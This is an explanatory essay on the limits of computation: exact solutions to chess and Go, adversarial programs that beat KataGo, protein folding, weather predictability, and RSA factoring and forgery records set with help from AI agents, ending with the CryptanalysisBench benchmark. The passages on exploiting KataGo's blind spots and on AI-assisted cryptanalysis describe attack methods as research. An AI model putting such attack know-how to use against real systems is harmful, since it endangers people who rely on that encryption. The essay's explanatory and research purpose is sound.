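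*On the number of chess positions* estimates that chess has 4.8 × 10^44 positions, based on a random sample of a million candidates, of which 56,011 were legal. That is about 10^24 times as many positions as in checkers. Chess players do have perfect answers for endgames with up to seven pieces, from the free tables announced in *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*, but a game starts with 32 pieces.

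Go has about 10^170 positions, and exact solutions exist only for very small boards. The Chinese rules forbid recreating any earlier position, so the value of a position can depend on how the players reached it, and a solver cannot always safely reuse a result from another sequence of moves. *Solving Go under Positional Superko* (Kharma and Schintke, 2026) proves a theorem about when reuse is safe. Using the theorem cuts the search about 6,000-fold compared with reusing a result only when the whole history matches. The paper's program solves the 5 × 5 board in 16 minutes with six threads, while the previous best needed 5.25 hours with six processes.

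The largest boards they solved have 30 points, and a full board has 361. Each point can be empty, black or white, so each added point can triple the number of positions. If the work grew at the same rate, a 6,000-fold reduction would allow about eight more points. The exact values can also depend on details that hardly affect ordinary play. On a 4 × 7 board, Black wins all 28 points under a simpler repetition rule but wins by only 12 under the Chinese rule.

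Strong programs solve an easier problem. They choose moves that beat the opponents they are likely to meet, without any guarantee that a move is right. In AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, neural networks suggest plausible moves and estimate who is winning, and a search explores only the most promising lines. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) gives a rough idea of how much search a good network can replace. The chess engine Stockfish had to examine about 81,000 positions to match Leela Chess Zero, an engine with a much larger network, examining 400.

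### How far the programs are from perfect play

Nobody can measure this directly for most positions. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) describes working out their exact value as hopelessly beyond both people and chess engines, so it measures human mistakes only in positions that the endgame tables cover.

Researchers can still catch some errors without knowing the right answers. In chess, a position and its mirror image must have the same value once castling is no longer possible, and so must the positions before and after a forced move. *Consistency Checks* found pairs like these that Leela rated clearly differently, so at least one rating in each pair was wrong. Stockfish also failed some of the checks. In Go, KataGo Books, a collection of openings analysed in depth by the program KataGo, records errors in the program's quick judgement that longer analysis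 corrected, even on a 7 × 7 board.

Handicap games give a cruder estimate of how close Go programs are to perfect play. In 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the leading human player, beat KataGo by two games to one with a two-stone handicap, which gave him extra moves at the start. An old saying among Go players was that a top professional would need three stones against a perfect opponent. Together these would put KataGo within about one stone of perfect play, but the saying was a guess from before strong programs existed, and three games are a small sample.

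### Weak opponents that beat superhuman Go programs

A program can play close to perfectly on average and still make very large errors in particular positions. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, looked for such errors by training a second program against a fixed copy of KataGo. This adversary could query KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights. It learned only from its own moves, and it used about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

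The adversary gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning is typically above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The adversary won 97% of games when KataGo made 4,096 search steps a move, which is more than KataGo needs to outplay any human. The adversary still won 72% when KataGo made ten million steps a move, which would take over an hour a move on good consumer hardware.

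The same adversary loses to human amateurs because it plays Go badly apart from this one trick. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the trick by studying the adversary's games, then won more than 90% of his own games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without help from a computer. He won even after giving the bot a nine-stone handicap.

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from ring positions. The original adversary then won almost no games, but after further training it won 47% of games against the improved network. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of this defence and two others. One alternated attack and defence for nine rounds. The other replaced the usual kind of neural network with a vision transformer, which processes the board differently, to see whether the old design had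 caused the blindness.

| Defence | Attacker's win rate | KataGo-style program's search steps per move |
|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | 91% | 512 |
| Ring positions in training, May 2024 | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 81% | 512 |
| Nine rounds, a different attacker | 42% | 65,536 |
| Vision transformer | 78% | 65,536 |

The 91% result came from a new attack, in which KataGo gives away two stones as if it could recapture them, but the rule against repeating positions forbids the recapture. The other attacks in the table were variants of the ring attack. Defending against any one fixed attack was easy, and some defences made new attacks much less effective when the program searched more. For example, one attacker's win rate fell from 81% at 512 search steps to 4% at 4,096. But none of the three defences stopped every newly trained attacker.

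Tseng and colleagues suspect that the cause is self-play. A program that trains against copies of itself seldom meets positions that neither copy would create. An opponent looking for mistakes can choose exactly those positions, so worst cases matter again. A program that had solved Go would not have this weakness, because it would never lose from a winning position. KataGo has the weaker property of being superhuman against people who try to play well.

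### Protein folding

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. The textbook version of the exact problem is to find the shape with the lowest free energy. *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026) gives the number of possible shapes for an average protein as about 10^300, far too many to try one by one.

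A large number of possibilities does not prove that a problem is hard, as the Ramsey numbers showed. The evidence that protein folding is hard comes from simplified models. In the best-known one, each unit of the protein chain is either H, which avoids water, or P, which does not. The chain lies on a grid and cannot cross itself. A fold is better when more pairs of H units sit next to each other on the grid, not counting neighbours along the chain.

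In 1998 Bonnie Berger and Tom Leighton proved that finding the best fold on a cubic grid is NP-hard. They considered chains with n³ H units and asked whether the H units could fill an n × n × n cube, the most compact arrangement possible. They showed how to turn a packing problem, in which items of various sizes must exactly fill a set of equal bins, into such a chain. The chain's H units can fill the cube if and only if the items can fill the bins. A fast method for folding every chain would therefore also quickly solve the packing problem, which is NP-complete.

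Real proteins fold anyway, often within milliseconds, because they are not worst cases. A chain that kept getting stuck in the wrong shape would usually be useless or harmful to its organism, so evolution has favoured chains that fold quickly and reliably. Scott Aaronson pointed out in 2005 that an artificial protein built to encode a hard 3-SAT problem would have no particular reason to fold as quickly as natural ones.

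Proteins also don't always fold into their lowest-energy shape. Alpha-lytic protease, a bacterial enzyme, folds with the help of an extra segment that later detaches. Its working shape has a higher free energy than the unfolded chain. Without the segment, it would take roughly 1,800 years for half of the molecules to fold. Biologists want to know the shape a protein takes in a cell, so for this enzyme, finding the lowest-energy shape would give them the wrong answer.

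AlphaFold, also from Google DeepMind, predicts the shape that researchers would probably find by experiment. It compares a protein's sequence with related sequences from other species. If two positions in the chain tend to mutate together, they probably touch in the folded shape. A network trained on about 150,000 experimentally determined structures uses these clues to produce coordinates within seconds. DeepMind used it to predict structures for about 200 million proteins.

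In this way AlphaFold avoids both searching through shapes and simulating folding. But it doesn't prove that the predicted structure has the lowest energy, and it provides little information about how the chain reaches that structure. Hassabis describes AlphaFold 2's output as a static snapshot, whereas many proteins change shape as they work.

The limits show up most clearly on molecules unlike those in the training data. CASP is a regular contest in which groups predict structures that experimenters have not yet published. In 2025, assessors of the 2024 round reported that entrants had collectively predicted the correct overall fold for every individual protein domain, a compact unit within a protein. Predictions of RNA structures were much less reliable and still depended heavily on having a similar known structure.

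Matthew Masters, Amr Mahmoud and Markus Lill reported a harsher test in 2025. They altered the pocket where a protein binds a small molecule, either removing the chemical groups that hold the molecule or filling the space with bulky ones. AlphaFold 3 and similar systems often left the molecule in its original place, even where it would overlap with other atoms. The systems had apparently learned more about where such molecules usually bind than about why they bind there. This may rarely matter for natural proteins, but it makes the predictions a poor substitute for physical calculations in designing new molecules.

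### Weather

In a conventional physics-based weather forecast, a computer divides the atmosphere into cells, estimates the conditions in each from observations, and applies equations of motion and heat to calculate how those conditions change in steps of a few minutes. An exact forecast would require knowing the exact state of the air everywhere and solving the equations perfectly, and no forecasting centre does either.

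Machine-learning forecasting models replace most of this calculation with patterns learned from past weather. Google DeepMind's GraphCast, published in 2023, was trained on 39 years of reconstructed global weather. It uses the current state of the weather and the state six hours earlier to predict the state six hours ahead, then uses that prediction as input for the next step. Forty steps give a ten-day forecast in less than a minute on one specialised chip. In its developers' tests, GraphCast was more accurate than the leading physics-based forecast on about 90% of 1,380 combinations of variable, height and lead time.

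Weather services have since adopted the approach. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began running a learned model alongside its physical one in February 2025. The centre reported that the learned model was up to 20% better on some measures and used about a thousandth of the energy per forecast, though it worked on a coarser grid. The US weather agency NOAA introduced a system based on GraphCast in December 2025. The system needed about 0.3% of the computing power of the agency's physical model and improved most forecasts, but it was worse at predicting the intensity of tropical cyclones.

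Learned weather models still depend on physical models, which helped to reconstruct the past weather they trained on and help to estimate the starting conditions for their forecasts. Learned models also do worse on some rare events. Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues found in 2025 that the European centre's physical model beat leading learned models on record-breaking heat, cold and wind, whose severity the learned models tended to underestimate. Learned models rely on patterns in past weather, which are little help in predicting conditions outside that range.

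Chaos limits how far ahead weather can be forecast, because small differences in the starting conditions grow until two forecasts no longer resemble each other. If errors double every two days, halving the initial error adds only two days of useful forecast. Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that the real situation is worse, because errors in small eddies grow faster than errors in large weather systems and then spread to larger scales.

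A common model of turbulence shows why this sets a cap. In the model, errors spread from each eddy to eddies twice its size, and halving the eddy's size multiplies the time this takes by about 0.63. If, for illustration, the last step, to the largest weather systems, takes five days, then errors that start in ever smaller eddies take 5 × (1 + 0.63 + 0.63² + ...) days to reach that scale, which stays below 14 days however many terms are added. Using simulations, Fuqing Zhang and colleagues estimated in 2019 that day-to-day weather in the middle latitudes can be predicted at most about two weeks ahead.

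A 2025 experiment by Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim seems to contradict the two-week limit on weather forecasts. They adjusted GraphCast's starting conditions and obtained forecasts that remained skilful for more than 30 days. But they chose the adjustments using the weather that followed, which no forecaster has in advance. Models like GraphCast may also not reproduce chaos correctly. Tobias Selz and George Craig found in 2023 that very small errors grow rapidly in physical models but not in Pangu-Weather, a system similar to GraphCast. Vonich and Hakim's experiment suggests that better starting conditions could improve current forecasts, but it is weak evidence against a two-week limit.

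A superintelligence would face the same limit, because it would lack information about the present that more computation cannot supply. It could still forecast averages, such as the chance of a wet season, or improve forecasts for the days before errors grow too large.

### Hassabis's conjecture

Based on AlphaGo and AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's head Demis Hassabis conjectured in his Nobel lecture that any pattern found in nature can be "efficiently discovered and modeled by a classical learning algorithm" (quoted in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Demis Hassabis*). A classical algorithm is one that runs on an ordinary computer rather than a quantum one.

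Hassabis's reason is that natural things have survived some process of selection. Evolution shaped proteins, weathering shaped mountains, and planets remain in the orbits that proved stable. Things that survive have structure, and a neural network that learns this structure can ignore most of the possibilities. Hassabis suspects that P and NP differ, but he suggests that a large amount of computation during training can make it possible to later answer some very complex questions nearly optimally in polynomial time.

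Complexity theorists model computation done in advance by giving an algorithm a polynomial-sized piece of "advice", which may take any amount of work to prepare but must serve for all inputs of a given size. Richard Karp and Richard Lipton showed in 1980 that if such advice made NP-complete problems solvable in polynomial time, a hierarchy of harder problems would collapse to a low level, which most theorists think very unlikely. So training probably can't get around worst-case hardness, though it can help with typical natural cases.

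The examples also support "polynomial time" less than they may seem to. AlphaGo played on only one size of board, which doesn't show how the work grows with board size. "Nearly optimal" is uncertain too, because nobody knows the optimal moves and a simple trick defeated KataGo, which uses a method similar to AlphaGo's.

It is also unclear what counts as nature. Hassabis concedes that chaotic systems could be hard to model, but weather is both chaotic and natural. A large quantum computer would be a physical system that factors numbers quickly, so an ordinary computer that could efficiently model every physical system could factor them quickly too. Hassabis would have to exclude quantum computers from nature or accept that ordinary computers can factor quickly. In the podcast he names factoring as a possible exception, because there may be no pattern in the numbers for a network to learn.

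For ciphers the objection is stronger, because their designers try to remove every usable pattern. Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali proved in the 1980s that if one-way functions exist, people can build functions with a secret key whose outputs no polynomial-time method can tell from random ones, even if the method may choose the inputs. No efficient learner could predict such a function noticeably better than by guessing, however many examples it had time to study. If secure encryption exists, the conjecture can be true only if it excludes such functions.

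Some people have nevertheless read Hassabis's optimism as a warning about encryption. In TechRadar's *Is AI a threat to our current encryption standards?*, Andersen Cheng argues that AlphaFold's success brings the threat closer. Cheng founded Post-Quantum, which sells encryption meant to resist quantum computers, so he has a commercial interest in the claim. But AlphaFold had 150,000 solved examples and the results of billions of years of selection to learn from, and a randomly chosen key has no counterpart to either. Cheng's other argument, that AI might help researchers combine existing mathematical ideas into a new attack, is more plausible. Such an attack would require a flaw or structure in the underlying problem, but not a pattern in the keys.

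## Factoring the RSA numbers

Factoring, which Hassabis named as a possible exception to his conjecture, has no easier version that could be solved instead, and a single division is enough to check any proposed factor. The most heavily studied case is the product of two large secret primes, because the encryption system RSA depends on such products being hard to factor.

Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman invented RSA in 1977. The owner of a key picks two primes, publishes their product N and a number e, and uses the primes to calculate a private number d. To sign a message, written as a number m, the owner raises m to the power d and publishes the remainder on division by N. Anyone can check the signature by raising it to the power e and taking the remainder again, which gives back m. For example, if N is 33, e is 3 and d is 7, the signature of 4 is 16, because 4^7 is 16,384, which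 leaves a remainder of 16 on division by 33. Raising 16 to the power 3 gives 4,096, which leaves a remainder of 4. Anyone who can factor 33 into 3 and 11 can calculate d and sign as the owner. Encryption uses the same operations in the opposite order.

### The challenge numbers

In 1991 the company founded by the three inventors began publishing products of two secret primes as a public challenge, with cash prizes for some of them. The published numbers eventually ranged from 100 to 617 decimal digits. As Cook points out in *New RSA number factored*, some are named for their length in decimal digits and others for their length in binary digits, or bits. RSA-768, which has 768 bits, is therefore smaller than RSA-260, which has 260 decimal digits.

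These numbers make a good test. Most large numbers are easy to factor at least partly (half of them are even), but a product of two random primes of similar length has no small factor. The numbers come in increasing sizes, so someone with a new method can try it on the small ones first and measure how the work grows. There is also no list of the later numbers' factors for a language model to have memorised, because the company said it had destroyed the hard drive of the computer that generated them.

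*Do Alice and Bob Dream of the Oracle?* (2026), a paper on AI and code-breaking, argues that the whole field suits autonomous systems for similar reasons, since its goals are exact and its feedback is immediate. But it also reports that language models stall on difficult problems of this kind unless people build other tools around the models. A correct factor proves that someone found it but doesn't show how, and this gap in the test caused some confusion in 2026.

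### From trial division to the number field sieve

Trial division tests 2, 3, 5 and so on until one of them divides N. It may have to continue up to the square root of N, which is about 2^(n/2) for an n-bit number and about 10^125 for RSA-250.

Faster methods look for two squares, x² and y², that leave the same remainder when divided by N. N then divides their difference, x² − y², which equals (x − y)(x + y). Unless N divides one of the brackets, each bracket shares a factor with N, and Euclid's algorithm finds that factor almost instantly.

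One way to factor 1,649 is to try numbers just above its square root, which is about 40.6. The square of 41 exceeds 1,649 by 32, and the square of 43 exceeds it by 200. Neither 32 nor 200 is a square, but their product is 6,400, or 80². Since 41 × 43 leaves the remainder 114 when divided by 1,649, the squares of 114 and 80 leave the same remainder. The difference between 114 and 80 is 34, which shares the factor 17 with 1,649, so 1,649 = 17 × 97.

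The quadratic sieve, which Carl Pomerance devised in 1981, automates the search for numbers like 32 (2^5) and 200 (2^3 × 5^2), which are useful because they have only small prime factors. A program can find such numbers quickly because the values divisible by a given prime occur at regular intervals. It then records how many times each prime divides each number, and uses linear algebra to find a set whose product is a square. Lawrence, in *quadratic sieve*, estimates the running time for an n-bit number at roughly 2^√n.

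The number field sieve, which grew out of an idea that John Pollard circulated in 1988, uses much smaller numbers. It works in two number systems at once, the ordinary whole numbers and a second system that includes a root of a carefully chosen polynomial. It looks for pairs of numbers, one from each system, that both have only small prime factors. Smaller numbers are more likely to have this property, so fewer candidates fail.

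Lenstra and Pomerance (1992), in *A rigorous time bound for factoring integers*, use a notation that puts all these methods on one scale:

L_N[a, b] = exp(b (ln N)^a (ln ln N)^(1 − a))

If a is 1, this equals N^b, which is exponential in the number of digits. If a is 0, it equals (ln N)^b, which is polynomial. The known methods for ordinary computers lie in between or at the exponential end.

| Method | Running time | Steps for RSA-250 | Steps for a 2,048-bit number |
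|---|---|---|---|
| Trial division | L_N[1, 1/2] | 10^125 | 10^308 |
| Quadratic sieve | L_N[1/2, 1] | 10^26 | 10^44 |
| Number field sieve | L_N[1/3, 1.923] | 10^24 | 10^35 |

The formulas leave out correction terms, so they are better for comparing two sizes than for predicting the actual amount of computation. *cuda-mpqs* (Heinrichs and Januszewski, July 2026) reports factoring the 512-bit RSA-155 with a quadratic sieve on graphics chips (GPUs). The formulas for the two sieves differ by a factor of only about four at that size, but by a factor of almost a billion at 2,048 bits, a common key size today.

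Factoring RSA-250 took about 2,700 core-years, where a core-year is one processor core running for a year. Factoring a 2,048-bit number would take about 2.4 × 10^11 times as much work, according to the number field sieve's formula. That is about 6 × 10^14 core-years, or more than 600,000 years on a billion cores.

A new algorithm could change this far more than new hardware. If someone found a method with a equal to 1/4 and the same b, factoring a 2,048-bit number would take about a fourteenth of the work that RSA-250 took. A similar improvement has occurred for a related problem, the discrete logarithm, where a known number is raised to an unknown power in a finite number system and the task is to find the power from the result. The best methods had a equal to 1/3 for decades. In 2013 Antoine Joux lowered it to 1/4 for one family of these systems, and within months he and three colleagues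 had a nearly polynomial method for the same family. Their method relies on special structure in that family, and nobody has adapted it to factoring. Even so, their result weakens the argument that factoring must be hard because a has stayed at 1/3 since around 1990.

### A proven bound for enormous numbers

Nobody has proved the number field sieve's running time. The estimate assumes that the numbers the sieve generates have only small prime factors about as often as random numbers of the same size. The best proven bound for factoring was Lenstra and Pomerance's L_N[1/2, 1] from 1992.

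On 25 November 2026 Google published six papers by Cogentic, a system of AI agents based on its Gemini 4 model. One claims to prove a bound of L_N[1/3, 105], according to Exame's *Sem ajuda humana, IA do Google pode ter batido marca matemática* (2026). Google says in its documentation that Cogentic produced the proof, and a version for the proof checker Lean, with no human help after the initial instruction. Google had not released the Lean files when it published the paper.

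If the proof is right, an AI system has found new mathematics. But the 105 makes the method too slow for numbers of practical size. For a 2,048-bit number, the formula gives about 10^1921 steps, far more than trial division needs. If we ignore the smaller terms, the new bound is better than the 1992 bound only for numbers with at least about 18 trillion digits. The paper gives theorists a firmer guarantee for very large numbers, but people who use RSA don't need to change anything because of it.

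### Shor's algorithm

In 1994 Peter Shor found a polynomial-time method for factoring, but it needs a quantum computer. It relies on the fact that the remainders of successive powers eventually repeat. Dividing the powers of 2 by 15 leaves remainders of 2, 4, 8, 1 and then the same four again, so the period is 4. Raising 2 to half the period gives 2² = 4, and the numbers on either side of that result, 3 and 5, are the factors of 15. Some starting numbers (here 2) fail, and one then tries another.

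For a large N, the period can have hundreds of digits, and no known method finds it quickly on an ordinary computer. A quantum computer can put its quantum bits, or qubits, into a combination of very many powers. The parts of this combination then interfere, much as waves do, so a measurement is likely to reveal the period.

Existing quantum computers are far too small to factor the numbers used in RSA keys. IBM's Condor chip, for example, has 1,121 qubits. But estimates of the size needed have fallen quickly. Earlier estimates were around 20 million qubits. Jacobs reports in *Google research shows quantum computers could break RSA encryption sooner than expected* that Craig Gidney of Google estimated in 2025 that fewer than a million error-prone qubits could factor a 2,048-bit number in under a week.

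In 2026 a group in Sydney reduced the estimate to fewer than 100,000 physical qubits by using quantum versions of low-density parity-check codes to correct errors. Aaronson, in *On reducing the cost of breaking RSA-2048 to 100,000 physical qubits*, called the claim plausible but had not verified it. His main worry was that these codes are harder to build because they need joint measurements of distant qubits. Infosecurity Magazine reports that a paper of 23 November 2026 used AI-assisted optimisation to make the quantum attack on RSA-2048 even more efficient.

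These reductions come from better error correction and better circuits, and all of them still rely on Shor's idea. A superintelligence that could help people build a large quantum computer could use Shor's 1994 algorithm to break RSA, even without a fast factoring method for ordinary computers.

### RSA-250, RSA-260 and RSA-896

The recent records in the table below were all set with the number field sieve. The last column gives the work needed to factor each number according to the sieve's formula, with RSA-250 set to 1.

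| Number | Bits | First factored | Work compared with RSA-250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-155 | 512 | 1999 | 1/37,000 |
| RSA-768 | 768 | 2009 | 1/6 |
| RSA-250 | 829 | February 2020 | 1 |
| RSA-260 | 862 | September 2026 | 2.6 |
| RSA-896 | 896 | September 2026 | 6.7 |
| Typical 1,024-bit key | 1,024 | No known case | 200 |
| Typical 2,048-bit key | 2,048 | No known case | 240 billion |

A team from France and the United States factored RSA-250 on tens of thousands of machines over a few months. *RSA-250 Factored* (Schneier, 2020) lists 2,450 core-years for sieving and 250 for linear algebra. The team used CADO-NFS, free software that its members at the French institute Inria had developed.

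On 3 September 2026, Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, posted a 130-digit factor of RSA-260 online and joked that he had used pencil and paper. Anyone could confirm the factor immediately, but outsiders did not know how he had found it. Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* suggested that he had sampled primes at random until one divided the number, apparently without AI.

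Random sampling cannot work at this size. About 3 in every 1,000 numbers of around 130 digits are prime, so there are about 3 × 10^127 primes with exactly 130 digits, and only two of them divide RSA-260. At 10^21 guesses a second, the search would take about 10^98 years or more.

Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* summarises the technical account Lu published on 9 September. Lu used the number field sieve, with a heavily optimised version of CADO-NFS that ran the most demanding parts on GPUs. The sieving produced about 13.85 billion relations (records of numbers with only small prime factors), 8.3 billion of them distinct. The linear algebra then involved a matrix with about 656 million rows.

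The computation took about 4,900 GPU-days, including 3,813 for sieving, and finished within about two weeks. Lu estimated its cost at about $414,000 at market prices. Devin, Cognition's AI programming agent, helped to write and optimise the GPU code, tune the settings and organise the runs.

None of this was new mathematics. Emmanuel Thomé, of the RSA-250 team, told Scientific American that he expected RSA-260 to take roughly three times as much computation as RSA-250, close to the 2.6 that the formula gives. That would be about 7,000 core-years on the RSA-250 team's processors. Lu used about 13.5 GPU-years, so one GPU-year replaced roughly 500 core-years. That ratio reflects both faster chips and better code. Lu estimates that the practical cost of sieving fell about tenfold compared with the best publicly known work before his.

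The record lasted less than a month. Steve Weis, an engineer at Anthropic, factored RSA-896 later in September with help from the company's model Claude and up to 2,048 high-end GPUs, according to Freedom Bunker's *After Musk Says He Has “Heard This From A Few People,” Germany* (2026). The size of the computation gives no reason to suspect a faster method. At Lu's level of efficiency, the formula predicts about 12,700 GPU-days for RSA-896, or a little over six days on 2,048 GPUs. Weis said his work does not affect RSA-2048.

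His caution is justified. Factoring a 2,048-bit number takes about 35 billion times as much work as factoring RSA-896, so engineers would have to repeat Lu's tenfold saving more than ten times in a row to close the gap. At Lu's prices, factoring one such key with the number field sieve would cost about $4 × 10^16, more than 300 times the world's yearly economic output. AI systems that write excellent code can lower that cost, but are very unlikely to make it affordable without a better algorithm.

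### Forging signatures without factoring

An attacker can sometimes break RSA without knowing the primes. In the example with N equal to 33, the signature of 2 is 29 and the signature of 4 is 16. Their product, 464, leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 33, and 2 is the correct signature of 8. Someone who has the first two signatures can therefore forge the third without knowing d.

An attacker who can get the owner to sign chosen numbers can collect the signatures of many small primes and combine them. The number the attacker wants to sign will rarely factor into small primes, so a method from 2007 adapts the number field sieve to connect that number to others whose signatures the attacker already has.

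In September 2026, researchers at the University of California San Diego and Inria reported that they had done this for a 1,024-bit key. Хакер's *Новая атака снижает стойкость RSA и не требует факторизации* (2026) puts the work at about 2^65 operations, or 1,380 core-years. Factoring the same key would take about 2^80 operations, or between 500,000 and a million core-years. Scaling up from RSA-250 with the formula gives about 540,000 core-years. For a 2,048-bit key, Tom's Hardware's *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography* puts forging at 2^90 operations and factoring at 2^112.

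The researchers wrote all their code without AI and did not use GPUs. Nadia Heninger, one of the researchers, thinks AI and GPUs would almost certainly lower the cost further. Schneier (2026) stresses in *Entries Tagged "RSA"* that the idea is from 2007 and only the implementation is new.

He also stresses that the attack works only on signatures without padding. Most systems pad a message with fixed data before signing it, so an attacker cannot get them to sign an arbitrary number. One exception is Privacy Pass, whose tokens let people prove to a website that they passed a check without revealing who they are. An attacker would have to request about 2^43 tokens, which Heninger compares to a day of traffic at the internet company Cloudflare. Most implementations also change their keys regularly.

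In November Google DeepMind, working with researchers from the same two institutions, announced that its AI agents had weakened the protection padding gives. According to *Устаревшее шифрование раскрыто за секунды*, the agents showed that if an attacker controls about half or more of the data block to be signed, forging a signature is no harder than without padding. For 1,024-bit keys, this improved on the best known attack by a factor of 1,600.

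A test run used 3.5 times less processor time than before and less than a thousandth of the computation needed to factor the key. If "before" refers to September's attack, the run took about 400 core-years, which is consistent with the second figure but not with the article's headline claim that the agents broke the encryption in seconds.

Many ordinary signatures don't meet the condition. In a common format, the message determines only a 256-bit digest, which fills a quarter of a 1,024-bit block, and the rest of the block is fixed. The attacker can't freely choose even the digest, because a one-way function produces it. But the result appears to be new mathematics as well as engineering, since the agents found a way to forge signatures with less computation under a condition that people had thought safe.

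The agents also found a way to factor many keys of the same length together with less computation. Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange described in 2014 how an attacker can arrange the number field sieve so that one of its two number systems is the same for every key, which means the search for small prime factors in that system has to run only once. DeepMind's method improves on earlier batch techniques and reduces the average computation for each additional 1,024-bit key by a factor of 30.

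Neither discovery reduces the work needed to factor a single key. The forgery method produces signatures without finding the primes, and batch factoring saves work only by sharing it among many keys.

### The rumour about RSA-2048

These advances, together with the complexity proofs that OpenAI and Anthropic had announced in October and November, made a larger breakthrough seem possible. On 24 November 2026 Scott Aaronson wrote in a comment on his blog that he had repeatedly heard OpenAI and Anthropic had a polynomial-time method for factoring. He said he did not know how reliable this was and that the story might have changed in the retelling. *OpenAI и Anthropic заподозрили во взломе RSA* (2026) reports that Aaronson later struck out the comment and asked people not to cite it as confirmation.

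On 27 November Aaronson wrote that he had specific information about a coming breakthrough in theoretical code-breaking, and that it would not put current systems in immediate danger. Two days later 21 leading cryptographers launched the Cryptography Incident Review Group to advise on how to disclose a break. The same day Elon Musk replied to a post claiming that an AI company might have cracked RSA-2048. He said he had heard this from a few people. On 30 November Germany's federal cybersecurity agency said its experts were examining the matter.

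By then the rumour had merged two claims, that a polynomial-time factoring method had been found and that RSA keys in use could be broken. Such a method would be a historic discovery, but it might not break any key in use. IlSoftware.it's *L'AI ha davvero violato RSA?* gives the example of a method that takes n^10 steps for an n-bit number. For 2,048 bits that is about 1.3 × 10^33 steps, which would take 41 million years at 10^18 steps a second. The number field sieve's formula gives only about a hundred times as many steps.

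A practical break would have been easy to prove. RSA-2048 is also the name of the largest challenge number, and anyone who could factor it could have published one of its 309-digit factors without revealing the method, but nobody did. This is not conclusive, since a company might keep such a discovery secret while others replaced their keys, but the people spreading the rumour offered no other evidence.

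The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi, who had obtained a copy of the result Anthropic was about to publish, said on 30 November that it was significant but did not concern RSA. That evening Anthropic released a set of theoretical papers about lattice problems, which underlie newer encryption methods, and the speculation largely ended. Metz reports in *AI has not cracked encryption yet, but it is getting closer* that nobody has broken 2048-bit RSA.

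## Ciphers and hash functions: CryptanalysisBench and seven-round AES

A fast factoring method would break RSA, but the ciphers that encrypt most data don't depend on a famous mathematical problem. Two computers usually use public-key methods only to identify each other and agree on a secret key. They then encrypt everything else with a symmetric cipher, in which both sides use the same key. Its security depends on scrambling the data so thoroughly that nobody can find a pattern. In 2026 AI systems found some such patterns, mostly in designs that nobody uses and in deliberately weakened versions of ciphers that people use.

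### What counts as breaking a cipher

A block cipher uses a secret key to scramble a fixed-size block of data into another block of the same size. Anyone with the key can reverse the scrambling. The most widely used block cipher is the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adopted in 2001. AES-128, the version with a 128-bit key, encrypts 16 bytes at a time by repeating a short procedure, called a round, ten times. Each round replaces every byte using a fixed table called the S-box, rearranges the bytes, mixes them in groups of four (except in the last round) and combines the result with material from the key.

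Trying every key takes up to 2^128 trials. Cryptographers count any method that finds the key with less work as an attack, however impractical. They also allow the attacker generous conditions, such as having the key's owner encrypt any blocks the attacker chooses, which is called a chosen-plaintext attack. Even so, the best known attack on all ten rounds needs about 2^126 steps, roughly a quarter of the work of exhaustive search, according to Nasr and Carlini's *Cryptanalysis of 7-Round AES via the Algebraic Structure of its S-box*.

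A hash function condenses data of any length into a short digest, without using a secret key. People use the digest to check that a file hasn't changed or to sign a long message. An attack usually tries to find a collision, two different messages with the same digest. Collisions must exist, because there are more messages than digests, but finding one should be infeasible. If the digest has 128 bits, hashing random messages produces a collision after about 2^64 attempts, so an attack has to succeed in fewer.

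A block cipher can also serve as the core of a hash function. One construction encrypts a message block with a public starting value as the key, then combines the output with the message. *Do Alice and Bob Dream of the Oracle?* lists two 16-byte messages that differ in only two bytes and give the same digest (a collision) under this construction when AES is cut from ten rounds to six. It also reports a collision for seven rounds, but only in an easier version of the problem, where the attacker can also choose the starting value.

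Researchers study such reduced-round ciphers because attacks on the full cipher fail without showing how close they came. The number of rounds an attack can reach roughly indicates the safety margin, and a technique that works on a few rounds may later extend to more. The number of steps an attack needs rises steeply with each round. *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) puts the best known attacks on five, six and seven rounds of AES at roughly 2^16, 2^40 and 2^100 steps. A laptop can perform 2^16 steps in well under a second, but 2^100 steps would be impractical even for an attacker who had the necessary data and memory.

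### How CryptanalysisBench works

CryptanalysisBench, published in July 2026, tests whether AI systems can find attacks on real cryptographic designs. Its 191 tasks cover six families: block ciphers, hash functions, ciphers that also detect tampering, digital signatures, public-key encryption, and methods for agreeing on a secret key. Most of the designs are losing entries from four NIST competitions. Their inventors meant them to be secure, whereas many earlier tests used toy ciphers or puzzles with planted weaknesses.

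- Tier 1 has 49 designs with known practical attacks.
- Tier 2 has 142 designs for which, with four exceptions, Fluri and colleagues could find no published practical attack. Each appears at full strength and in up to three weakened versions. Where a design had no customary way of weakening it, an AI model proposed versions that should take about 2^30 to 2^40, 2^40 to 2^60 and 2^60 to 2^80 steps to break.
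- The challenge set has seven production ciphers, including AES and ChaCha, each cut down to the largest number of rounds for which someone has described an attack that is too slow to run. For AES, that number is seven.

An AI agent receives the source code of a design and the rules of a game, where the goal may be to recover the key, forge a message or find a collision. A separate program holds the secrets and answers only the queries that the rules allow. The agent then submits a script, and the checker runs it against freshly chosen secrets. In games where the script only has to tell two cases apart, it must be right in at least 17 of 20 trials, which random guessing would achieve about 0.1% of the time.

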